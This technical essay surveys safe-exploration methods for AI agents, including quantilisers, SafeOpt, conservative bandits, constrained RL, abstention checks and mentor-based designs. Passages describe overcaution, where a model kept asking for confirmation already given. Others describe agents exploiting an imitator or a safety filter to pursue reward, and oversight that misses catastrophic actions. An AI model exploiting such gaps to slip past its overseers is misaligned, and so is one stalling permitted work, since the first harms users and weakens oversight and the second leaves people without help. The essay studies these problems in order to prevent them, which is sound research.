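Quantilisation uses randomness as a safeguard. Jessica Taylor introduced it in *Quantilizers* (2015) for agents whose stated objective leaves out some of what people care about. The agent starts with a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the clean-up plans that competent people would choose. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The agent imitates people when q = 1 and comes closer to always choosing the highest-ranked plan as q approaches 0.

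The agent can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. For any hidden cost c that is never negative, this gives

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of γ

MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most 10 times that from the trusted distribution, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. In its example of a system designed to reduce cancer, a maximiser might lower cancer rates by causing more deaths from another disease, but a quantiliser is unlikely to choose such a plan if it has low probability under γ.

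The designer has to choose q. Suppose people's clean-up plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 1 plan in 100,000 destroys an irreplaceable file, at a loss of 5,000 that the score leaves out. The average hidden loss under γ is then 0.05:

| q | Average score | Largest possible expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate people) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
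| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

The best guarantee comes from q = 0.1. A smaller q adds almost nothing to the score but may greatly increase the hidden loss. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy achieves a higher score for the same limit on hidden loss.

A designer could also use a quantiliser to choose exploratory actions. In the epsilon-greedy example, the agent explored about 100 times in 10,000 steps and had an 86% chance of taking a fatal action. If people take that action only once in 100,000 choices and the agent explores with a 0.1-quantiliser, each exploratory action has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, and the overall risk falls to at most about 1%. The drawback is that the agent will never discover something that people never try.

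A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard against rare disasters than quantilisation. Suppose γ gives a plan a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the reward model rates that plan 1 and every other plan 0. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the plan's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, and chooses it 18% of the time. The 0.1-quantiliser would choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

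### Where the bound is useless

If 1% of the plans in the trusted distribution are disastrous and the agent uses q = 0.01, the bound allows a 100% chance of disaster. The quantiliser reaches this limit if the disastrous plans are also the highest-scoring ones. The bound is therefore useful only if people choose disastrous plans at a rate well below q.

Selection can easily go this far in language models. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate N answers, discard those that a safety filter rejects and return the highest-scoring answer left. If 1% of the generated answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe one about 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% with N = 500. Choosing the best of N can make an answer at most N times as likely as in a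 single draw, so generating more answers is similar to lowering q.

Wachi and colleagues proved that limiting how far the system departs from the distribution of answers that pass the filter bounds the chance of an unsafe answer, and that this bound doesn't grow with N. They limit an average measure of this departure. If 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe and the system departs as far as a 0.1-quantiliser does, their bound allows an unsafe answer up to 31% of the time, compared with 10% under the quantiliser's own bound. Under either limit, the system can still give unsafe answers that the filter let through.

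Hidden gains can also make the bound fail. Suppose a tenth of people's plans have a hidden loss of 100 and another tenth have a hidden gain of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.1-quantiliser may choose only the plans with the loss. *When to use quantilization* notes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, choosing the best-looking action may be preferable.

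MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that five steps in sequence would erase the only copy of an archive, and that a person would take each step 10% of the time. A person who chose each step independently would erase the archive once in 100,000 times. An agent that applied a 0.1-quantiliser at each step could erase it every time, even though no single step would be unusual. If the agent instead applied the quantiliser to complete five-step plans, it would erase the archive at most once in 10,000 times.

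An agent may also have to explore before it can quantilise. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If 20 states qualify and one of them has a false observed reward, the agent has only a 5% chance of settling in that one. But by then it has already visited every state, including any traps.

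In practice, the trusted distribution will often be a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to such a model doesn't keep an agent close to the people the model imitates. Suppose the owner would never format the drive, but the model was trained on too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 could then format the drive every time and still satisfy its bound relative to the model.

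The main theorem of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues concerns an agent that receives a KL penalty for departing from an idealised Bayesian imitator. In a situation without precedent, the imitator has to give some probability to any simple behaviour, including "maximise the reward". The agent can therefore wait for the first unprecedented event and then pursue near-maximal reward while departing only slightly from the imitator. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. They also trained an agent with a penalty for departing from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent exploited the probability that the model gives to simple behaviour, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

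### Random noise or a coherent plan

Hubinger claimed that random noise is easier to make safe than learned exploration, whereas Amodei and colleagues warned that a coherent bad plan may do more harm than random actions. Both suggest caution about agents that explore according to a plan, but neither makes random noise safe. Thompson sampling allows a direct comparison, because the designer can choose how long the assistant acts on each draw. Take the assistant with the fixed 2% belief that its owner wants all 1,000 files deleted, and suppose the belief is false:

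| | New draw for each file | One draw for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of files lost | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of losing at least one file | Almost 100% | 2% |
| Chance of losing one particular file | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of losing every file | Practically 0% | 2% |

An owner who can tolerate losing 20 files but not the whole drive should prefer separate draws. If losing even one file would be a disaster, a single draw is much safer. The warning from Amodei and colleagues therefore applies to harm that builds up over many steps, but not to harm that a single step can cause.

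This holds even more strongly for harm that requires several particular steps in order, such as turning off the backup, emptying the bin and overwriting the disk. With 50 commands and ε = 1%, an epsilon-greedy agent has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of exploring these three commands in a row from any given starting point. An agent that acts on a mistaken hypothesis for long enough will carry out all three if the hypothesis calls for them.

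Hubinger's point is mainly that random exploration is easier to check than learned exploration. Random actions don't depend on the agent's aims, so a designer can measure their effects in a copy of the environment. If 30,000 random actions cause no harm, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such actions are harmful there. The same test is less informative about an agent that has learned to explore, because the agent may explore differently in situations the test did not include.

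His conclusion depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes, and Shah replied that an agent using epsilon-greedy exploration can fall into traps. Adding noise may also make a safe policy dangerous. For example, a robot's shortest route may run for ten steps along the edge of a cliff. If the robot moves in one of four directions at random 10% of the time, it has a 22% chance of falling off. The designer has to test the policy with the noise included, and test it again when the policy changes.

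The line between learned and hand-written rules is also unclear. Hubinger put entropy bonuses on the learned side because they train the policy itself to explore, while Shah grouped them with epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann sampling as rules that people wrote. For safety, it matters more whether the designer can say how likely each action is before the agent takes it. The designer can do this in every state with epsilon-greedy or with a quantiliser whose trusted distribution is known. For the file assistant, the designer can also restrict the random draw to actions that the owner can undo, such as moving files to the bin.

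## Limiting exploration when no one can be asked

Designers cannot always restrict an agent to actions that people can undo. An electrical stimulator implanted near a patient's spine can aid rehabilitation, but if the software that adjusts it causes a painful shock, nobody can undo the shock. If nobody knows in advance which settings will hurt, the designer needs a rule for which untried settings the software may test.

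### Expanding a set of safe actions

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt for this kind of problem. The designer supplies three things:

- a threshold h, below which a result counts as unsafe
- at least one setting that is already known to be safe
- a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the result can change per unit of distance between two settings

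SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, and so also a lower bound ℓ(x) on the result at setting x. If x is in the safe set, the agent may add another setting x′ at distance d(x, x′) when

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the stimulator has a single dial, L is 2 and h is 0. If the lower bound at position 1 is 0.6, the agent may turn the dial by up to 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Testing the new position may then allow it to go further:

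| Position tested | Lower bound after the test | Furthest position the agent may try next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| 1.70 | 0.04 | 1.72 |

The steps get shorter as the results approach the threshold. Among the safe settings that could be the best or whose results could enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest margin of error. Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler version that always picked the safe setting with the highest plausible result, but it sometimes got stuck because it never tested unpromising settings at the edge of the set.

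"Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes" proves that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. That setting may be much worse than the best one overall. If every position between 2 and 3 is painful, an agent starting below 2 will never try position 4, however good it is.

The experiments used recorded data. One test used muscle responses from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. Another used film ratings and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the overall average. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, its first four recommendations were all safe, while a standard algorithm's fourth was a film the user had rated below that average.

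Later work extended SafeOpt. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once, for use in robotics. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, even towards settings already known to be poor, and proposes expanding it only where the best setting might be. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) deals with systems whose state changes as they act, where the agent must also be able to get back from each state it visits.

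### When the margin of error is too small

SafeOpt is only as safe as its margin of error. In the original paper, the margin is √β standard deviations, where

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of the test, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, B limits how complicated the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about the function. Even if B and γ are both 1, the margin at the tenth test with δ = 5% is 211 standard deviations, which is so wide that the agent would hardly ever enlarge its safe set.

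Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of set the margin by a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, which invalidates the safety guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function with a margin of 2 standard deviations and a correct Lipschitz constant, and 2,862 of the runs tested at least one unsafe setting.

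Newer bounds are tight enough to use, but they still require the designer to know B, which is very hard to work out from practical knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues therefore developed LoSBO, a version whose safety doesn't depend on B. It still depends on L, which a designer can't safely estimate by experiment because the experiments would themselves have to be safe. If the designer sets L to 2 when it is really 4, the move of 0.3 from the first row of the table could produce a result of −0.6.

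*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does not use L and bases its safety estimates on the statistical model alone. The designer has one fewer number to guess, but nothing else protects the agent if the margin of error is too small.

### Saving up for a risky trial

SafeOpt is meant for cases where a single bad result is unacceptable. A business may be able to tolerate some bad results as long as its total income holds up. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. They keep track of a budget:

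Z = Σ μ(a) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀

The sum adds the average reward μ(a) of the action taken in each of the t rounds so far, μ₀ is the average reward of the usual action (the baseline), and α is the allowance. The agent may run a trial only if Z will stay at or above zero.

If the baseline earns 1 a round and the allowance is 10%, every round of the baseline adds 0.1 to the budget. A trial that earns nothing uses up 0.9, so the agent can afford one in every ten rounds. Worse trials have to wait longer:

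| Worst result of the trial | Earliest round in which the agent can afford it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| −50 | 510 |
| −5,000 | 50,010 |

The algorithm in the paper, Conservative UCB, assumes that no action has an average reward below zero, so in round 10 it would already allow the trial that could lose 50, instead of waiting until round 510. If the trial then lost 50, the company would have a total of −41 when it needed at least 9. The rule protects the company only if the designer knows how bad a trial can be.

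Conservative UCB alternates between saving and exploring. A simpler approach is to save first and then learn freely. If free learning could produce a regret of 100, the agent would have to use the baseline for 1,000 rounds first. Wu and colleagues proved that saving first multiplies the worst-case regret, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount to it.

The budget also allows an agent to do more harm after a long run of success. An assistant that had tidied drives well for 50,009 rounds would be allowed to destroy an irreplaceable file worth 5,000, which its owner would be unlikely to accept. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which every round must earn at least the required share of the baseline's reward. With a 10% allowance, the agent could never run a trial from which it expected no reward.

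Both rules concern expected rewards, and an action that does well on average can still go badly on a particular day. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the limit to the total reward the agent has actually received.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A designer can also measure harm separately from reward, so that doing the task well can't make up for it. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. It must maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this the standard framework for research on safe exploration.

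OpenAI built the Safety Gym environments to measure progress. In them, a robot incurs a cost when, for example, it runs into clutter. Packt Hub counted 18 environments for safe exploration and 9 more to check whether an agent could do the tasks at all. The release notes for *Safety Gym* (2019) emphasise that the benchmark compares how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while learning. An agent that drove perfectly only after thousands of collisions would therefore do badly.

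According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms of the time easily solved the simplest environments but could not solve the hardest. The algorithms included standard ones and versions with a Lagrangian penalty, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the cost is over the limit.

A penalty of this kind increases only after the agent has done harm. Suppose the file assistant may lose at most one needed file per clean-up. A careless routine loses five and earns 3 more reward than a careful routine, which loses one. If λ, the penalty per file over the limit, starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 for each such file, every careless clean-up raises it by 0.2. The assistant will switch to the careful routine once λ exceeds 0.75, because the penalty on the four extra files is then greater than 3. This takes four clean-ups, during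 which the owner loses 20 needed files.

More recent methods, such as the one in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, try to avoid this initial damage by starting from a known safe policy.

### Staying close to familiar situations

The theorems of Liaw and Plaut rule out committing without regard to how unfamiliar a situation is, but they leave room for an agent that explores only near what it knows. For T rounds and situations described by n features, their algorithm works as follows:

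1. Draw a trusted region with a radius of ln T around the most familiar input. Always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the region into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and keep a separate average of the rewards from committing in each cube.
3. Commit when an input falls into a cube, unless the cube's average, plus a margin for chance, plus L · √n · w, is below zero. In that case, abstain there from then on.

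The last term accounts for differences between inputs in the same cube. For an assistant that judges 1,000 drives by a single feature, with L = 1, the region extends to a distance of 6.9 and each cube is 0.1 wide. Committing inside the region can lose at most about 7, compared with 999 in the earlier example with distant drives.

SafeOpt tests a setting only if a pessimistic estimate of the result is acceptable. Liaw and Plaut's agent takes more risk inside its region, where it keeps committing until even an optimistic estimate is below zero. Suppose its clean-up routine is worth −0.8 on the drives in one cube, and the margin for chance is 0.9 after 10 commitments. The optimistic estimate is −0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the agent keeps committing. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of commitments, so if the average stays at −0.8, the estimate falls below zero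 after 17 commitments, when the agent has lost 13.6 in that cube.

The expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term counts the rounds in which the input is outside the trusted region, where the agent may miss good opportunities. The bound can be very loose. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. Ignoring constants and taking L + σ² as 1, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds with one feature, and about 10^20 rounds with two. Liaw and Plaut themselves say that the bound is most meaningful when there are few features.

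The cautious algorithm did much better in their simulations than the bound suggests. The simulations used a single feature and up to 500,000 rounds, and compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard bandit algorithm. The standard algorithm did well when the routine worked everywhere, and when the routine failed only on unfamiliar inputs that were rare. It did terribly when unfamiliar inputs were common and harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in all these cases. With the more spread-out inputs, about 5% would fall outside its trusted region over 500,000 rounds, and it would abstain on all of them.

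The agent has to know L and the amount of noise beforehand. It also learns about each cube separately, although a good result in one cube is evidence about its neighbours. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a future version could expand the trusted region around cubes that have proved good, which would make the algorithm more like SafeOpt.

### Abstention in language-model agents

A language-model agent doesn't usually have a numerical measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose checking whether specific conditions hold before the agent uses a tool. They describe three reasons to pause:

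- **Missing details:** a user asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus, but the company employs two Sarahs.
- **Unconfirmed facts:** the agent has restarted a server but cannot tell whether it is running again.
- **Missing approval:** the agent is about to pay out $5,000 without explicit permission for that payment.

The checks run in separate software that intercepts each tool call, so the agent can't decide to skip them. A second language model judges whether the user has given approval, without seeing the agent's reasoning. When a check fails, the agent has to ask for the missing detail, carry out a limited check of its own or hand the task to a person.

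Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 120 hazardous requests and 24 safe ones, with simulated tools for managing staff records and servers. They compared it with giving the agent no safety policy, and with adding a few cautious instructions to its prompt. Results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | Hazardous requests blocked: no policy / prompt / checks | Safe requests completed: no policy / prompt / checks |
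|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

Cautious instructions made GPT-4o almost useless, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checks blocked more of the hazardous requests in every model, and only Llama completed fewer safe requests with the checks than with no policy.

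The comparison favours the checks in some ways. Agents with no policy had instructions to work efficiently and "not delay". Agents with the checks had an extra instruction to go ahead if the user had already confirmed, which could account for much of the difference in safe requests completed. There were only 24 safe requests, so each one changes the result by about 4 percentage points.

The paper argues that agents proceed too readily because training and benchmarks reward finishing the task. It cites Kapoor and colleagues, who found that graders for web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

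If no one is available to answer, only part of this design still works. The agent can check whether a server is running, but it has to wait, possibly for a long time, to find out which Sarah the user meant or to get approval for the payment.

### When the agent cannot recognise harm

Most of these methods assume that the agent observes how much harm it has done. SafeOpt measures each result and compares it with a threshold the designer has set. In Safety Gym, the designers decide what counts as unsafe, and Liaw and Plaut's agent sees the reward each time it commits. An agent still learning what its principal wants may have none of this information. The file assistant, for example, is still trying to find out whether a deletion did harm.

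Wrong labels can remove the protection completely. In the earlier example, the assistant stopped after 17 clean-ups that were worth −0.8 each. Suppose the owner notices the damage only one time in five, and the assistant takes silence as mild approval, worth 0.1. The average reward it records is then 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08. Adding the 0.1 for differences within the cube raises the estimate to 0.02, which is above zero even before the margin for chance is added, so the assistant will probably never stop. More experience shrinks that margin but doesn't correct the recorded average.

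The assistant could ignore silence instead. It would then record an average of −0.8 and stop after about 85 clean-ups, since only a fifth would provide a label. But if the owner speaks up only when something is wrong, even an excellent routine will seem harmful, because the assistant will hear only about its rare failures. To interpret silence correctly, it needs to know how often the owner notices both good and bad results.

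A designer can avoid part of this problem by using limits that don't depend on the owner's preferences. For example, a limit could stop the assistant from permanently deleting any file, whatever its owner thinks of it, because whether a file can be restored depends on the drive and its backups. This limit wouldn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as moving a private document into a shared folder. The assistant could move the document back, but a colleague might already have read it.

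The agent can also avoid any action that would be harmful under at least one reward function it still considers plausible. This protects against mistaking a harmful action for a safe one, as long as the true reward function is among those it considers. However, it may leave the agent with no permissible option. For example, if a drive's owner might urgently need more space or might need every file on it, deleting files and leaving them alone are each harmful under some plausible reward function.

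### Is doing nothing harmless?

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining always earns exactly 0. This matters less if inaction always earns the same known negative reward. For instance, if leaving a drive alone always earns -0.2, the designer can add 0.2 to every reward so that abstaining earns 0 again.

The problem is more serious when the harm from abstaining varies from case to case. Suppose a drive is so full that new messages no longer arrive, which makes leaving it alone worth −1. A clean-up would do some damage and be worth −0.3. The algorithm compares −0.3 with an assumed 0 and learns to abstain, so the owner loses an extra 0.7 each time. Experience won't correct this, because the algorithm never estimates the value of abstaining.

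Exploration can also make a fallback less safe than it was. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when an agent's actions change its situation, returning to the baseline policy may not immediately add to its budget. The baseline's past record may come from states quite different from the one the agent has reached by exploring. For example, a driver who knows a safe route home may not be able to make much use of it after taking an unfamiliar turn.

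Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than either finishing it or never starting. If an agent shuts down a server and then pauses because it can't confirm the next step, the server stays off. If it deletes the original files before checking the copies, stopping won't bring them back.

A designer can look for points where stopping does damage by halting the agent after each step in a copy of the environment and measuring what happens next. At those points, the agent needs a specific fallback action, such as switching an old server back on. The agent should confirm that this action is still available before taking a step that might make the fallback necessary.

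## Leaving risky exploration to a mentor

If stopping halfway does damage and the agent doesn't know how to go on, it needs to hand over to a mentor who does. The agent can then learn from the mentor's actions without trying the dangerous alternatives itself. Designs differ mainly in when the agent calls the mentor and how much the mentor has to know.

### Blocking or approving actions

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the agent and blocks catastrophic actions. Saunders and colleagues proposed this in *Trial without Error* (2017) and called it human intervention. An AI overseer that has learned from the human's decisions later takes over. In Ebtekar and Cohen's description, the agent also receives a negative reward for every action the overseer flags.

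The penalty matters because any overseer will miss something. Suppose the AI overseer misses 1 catastrophic action in 100. If the agent attempts 500 of them, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets through. If the penalties teach it to stop after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 18%.

The overseer has to recognise a catastrophic action before the agent carries it out. When a mentor can do this, Cohen and colleagues consider oversight a better solution than their own, because it leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged. They doubt that mentors can always do so. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complex and unfamiliar to occur to them, and may not see the danger when an agent begins it. For example, the owner of the 1,000 files would stop a command that deletes their tax records, but might not react to a change in the backup settings that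 makes a later deletion permanent.

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) has the agent ask for approval in unfamiliar surroundings, so that nobody has to watch it all the time. If the agent has already asked f times in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability p^f, where the designer chooses p between 0 and 1. It always asks the first time, when f is 0. After three questions, the probability is 12.5% with p = 0.5 and 97% with p = 0.99. When it asks, the agent proposes two actions, and its "parent" picks one, accepts either, or rejects both and gets another pair.

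The agent trains its policy directly on these answers. Frye and Feige decided against having it infer a reward function, because the agent would still repeatedly try dangerous actions as it sought to maximise that function.

They tested the method on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. They trained agents from scratch 1,000 times with each of four methods:

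| Method | When the agent asks | Average deaths before it learned the best policy | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Never | 2,300 | 0 |
| Feedback on recorded actions only | After acting | 47 | 51 |
| Parenting with p = 0.5 | Mostly before acting | 15 | 31 |
| Parenting with p = 0.99 | Before acting | 0.6 | 49 |

The second and fourth methods used about the same number of questions, but asking before the action instead of after it reduced deaths from 47 to 0.6.

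The conditions were easy. A program played the parent and always answered correctly, and the agent judged whether a situation was familiar by the four squares next to it, which is enough when the only danger is water in one of those squares. Checking the immediate surroundings may not be enough when the danger is deleting an irreplaceable file, which may look just like the junk around it. Frye and Feige assume throughout that the parent understands the dangers, and they don't prove a limit on the number of deaths.

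Frye and Feige address the worry that an agent never gets better than its teacher. In a process they call maturation, the parent compares recorded clips of the agent's behaviour, and the clips gradually get longer. A parent who would reject an odd move on its own can then see what it leads to. In a plant-watering task, the simulated parent's own routine watered about two plants per episode, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning managed more than five. With clips of up to four steps, the parented agent came close to the best possible result. Frye and Feige also show that, with perfect feedback and a deterministic environment, maturation is equivalent to value iteration, a standard method that converges to the best policy.

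### Delegating in order to learn

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, also from 2019, has a regret bound. The agent hands a decision to an advisor when it isn't sure that an action is safe. According to Cohen and colleagues, it takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the advisor take that action there. The agent can come close to the best possible reward even if the advisor's actions are usually mediocre, as long as they are always safe and sometimes the best available.

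Suppose the advisor picks the best action in a state 5% of the time. The agent has to delegate 59 times in that state to have a 95% chance of seeing that action. With 100 states, it has to delegate 5,900 times, and with a million states, 59 million times. Plaut and colleagues point out that Kosoy's regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, and that the method assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. They argue that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice.

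Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed after proving that agents which try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated, does not need states to repeat. It has a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. It hands control to the mentor with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}

The sum runs over every whole number m ≥ 1 and, for each m, over k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions, and η sets how eager the agent is to learn. The agent considers every m because a good strategy may take many steps to produce good results. It looks back k steps so that it will probably let a mentor who has started an informative sequence of actions finish it.

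The weights add up to 1, and the weight for m = 1 is 0.5. If η is 0.1 and the agent expects 2 bits of information from a single step by the mentor, this term contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The agent then calls the mentor at least 10% of the time. Otherwise, it does whatever has the highest expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues proved two things about Mentee, provided that it doesn't look ever further ahead as it gets older:

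- The probability that it calls the mentor goes to zero. It starts with a finite amount to learn, and if it kept calling at some fixed rate, it would gain an infinite amount of information.
- Its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. By then it can predict the results both of its own policy and of the mentor's, so it would notice if the mentor's were better and switch.

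Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than this mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee called the mentor on 6.7% of steps. A mentor can therefore be enough even if it knows almost nothing except what to avoid.

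But Mentee is safe only in how it explores. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while taking the actions it estimates to be best. The second result also compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from wherever Mentee has ended up, so the result still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, from *Pessimism about Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), is cautious even when it isn't exploring, because it judges its options by the more pessimistic of its world models. In the earlier example with three reward models, an agent that went by the worst prediction would use the bin. Since harm is hard to define formally, Cohen and Hutter treated novelty as the warning sign. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that the agent uses a form of Thompson sampling to decide when to call its mentor, and that it eventually performs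 as well as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter did not prove how long this takes, and their safety bound weakens as the environment gets more complex.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues comes with a limit on how much it can lose in a given number of steps. It also avoids a difficulty that affects most methods without a mentor, because it never has to observe a reward or recognise harm. All it sees is the current state and, when it asks, what the mentor would do there. For a job of T steps, one version works as follows:

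1. The agent starts with a list of policies that the mentor might be following, all with equal weight.
2. In each state, it proposes an action by a weighted lottery. If policies with 70% of the weight would delete a file, it proposes deletion with probability 0.7.
3. It then looks through the unfamiliar states in which it asked for help and the mentor took the action it is now proposing. If none of these is within a distance ε of the current state, it asks, does what the mentor would do and remembers the case.
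4. If there is one within ε, it carries out its own proposal.
5. In any state, familiar or not, it also asks with a small fixed probability in order to learn. It then divides the weight of every policy that would have acted differently by about 2.7 and rescales the weights.

Under the third step, a state is familiar only for a particular action. If the owner once moved some old invoices to the bin, the assistant may do the same with similar invoices, but it still has to ask before deleting them permanently.

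The guarantee rests on the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. With L as the most that its quality can change per unit of distance, a wrong proposal in a familiar state adds at most L × ε to the risk of an irreversible error. Take a million steps, one feature and L = 1, and leave out constants and logarithms:

1. The agent sets ε to 0.001 and asks at random on about 3.2% of steps, or 32,000 times.
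2. These answers teach it the mentor's policy well enough that it makes only about 32 wrong proposals.
3. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is about 0.032.
4. An irreversible error can cost up to 1 on every remaining step, so the regret is at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000.

For n features, this becomes the earlier bound of about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) on both the regret and the number of questions. Both are sublinear, so the agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking go to zero as T grows. The regret includes lasting losses because the agent and the mentor start from the same state.

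Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent with infinitely many possible states, no resets and errors that it can't undo. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the agent doesn't have to know L. But sublinear growth can still be very fast growth, and it gets faster with every feature:

| Features | Exponent | Distance that counts as familiar | Questions in a million steps | Job length at which the agent asks on 1% of steps |
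|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10^8 steps |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10^12 steps |
| 5 | 11/12 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 10^24 steps |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 10^44 steps |

This is because the agent needs examples from all over the space of possible states. It needs around 1,000 examples to have one within about 0.001 of every point on a line of length 1. In ten dimensions, it needs about 285,000, even if the nearest example can be 0.28 away. The regret bound has the same exponent, so with ten features, an agent that can lose at most a million is guaranteed to lose no more than about 534,000.

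Real agents need far more than ten features to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that the mentor doesn't have to provide them all. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly and knows which family of policies includes the mentor's.

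Another limitation is that the agent learns to act like the mentor. If the mentor is an IT administrator who doesn't know what the owner of the drive wants, the agent won't find out either. For preference exploration, the mentor should therefore be the principal or someone who knows the principal's wishes.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen designed an agent that can do better than its mentors but still lets them try anything new first. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very bad reward of −L (unrelated to the L above). After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new, like an employee in "golden handcuffs" who is too well paid to leave.

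At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. If it has already given a mentor control for several steps, the mentor continues.
2. If not, the agent calculates the highest expected value it could achieve. If this is −1 or less, it gives a mentor control for one step and then checks again.
3. With probability η(t), it picks a mentor at random and gives them control for the next H(t) steps.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

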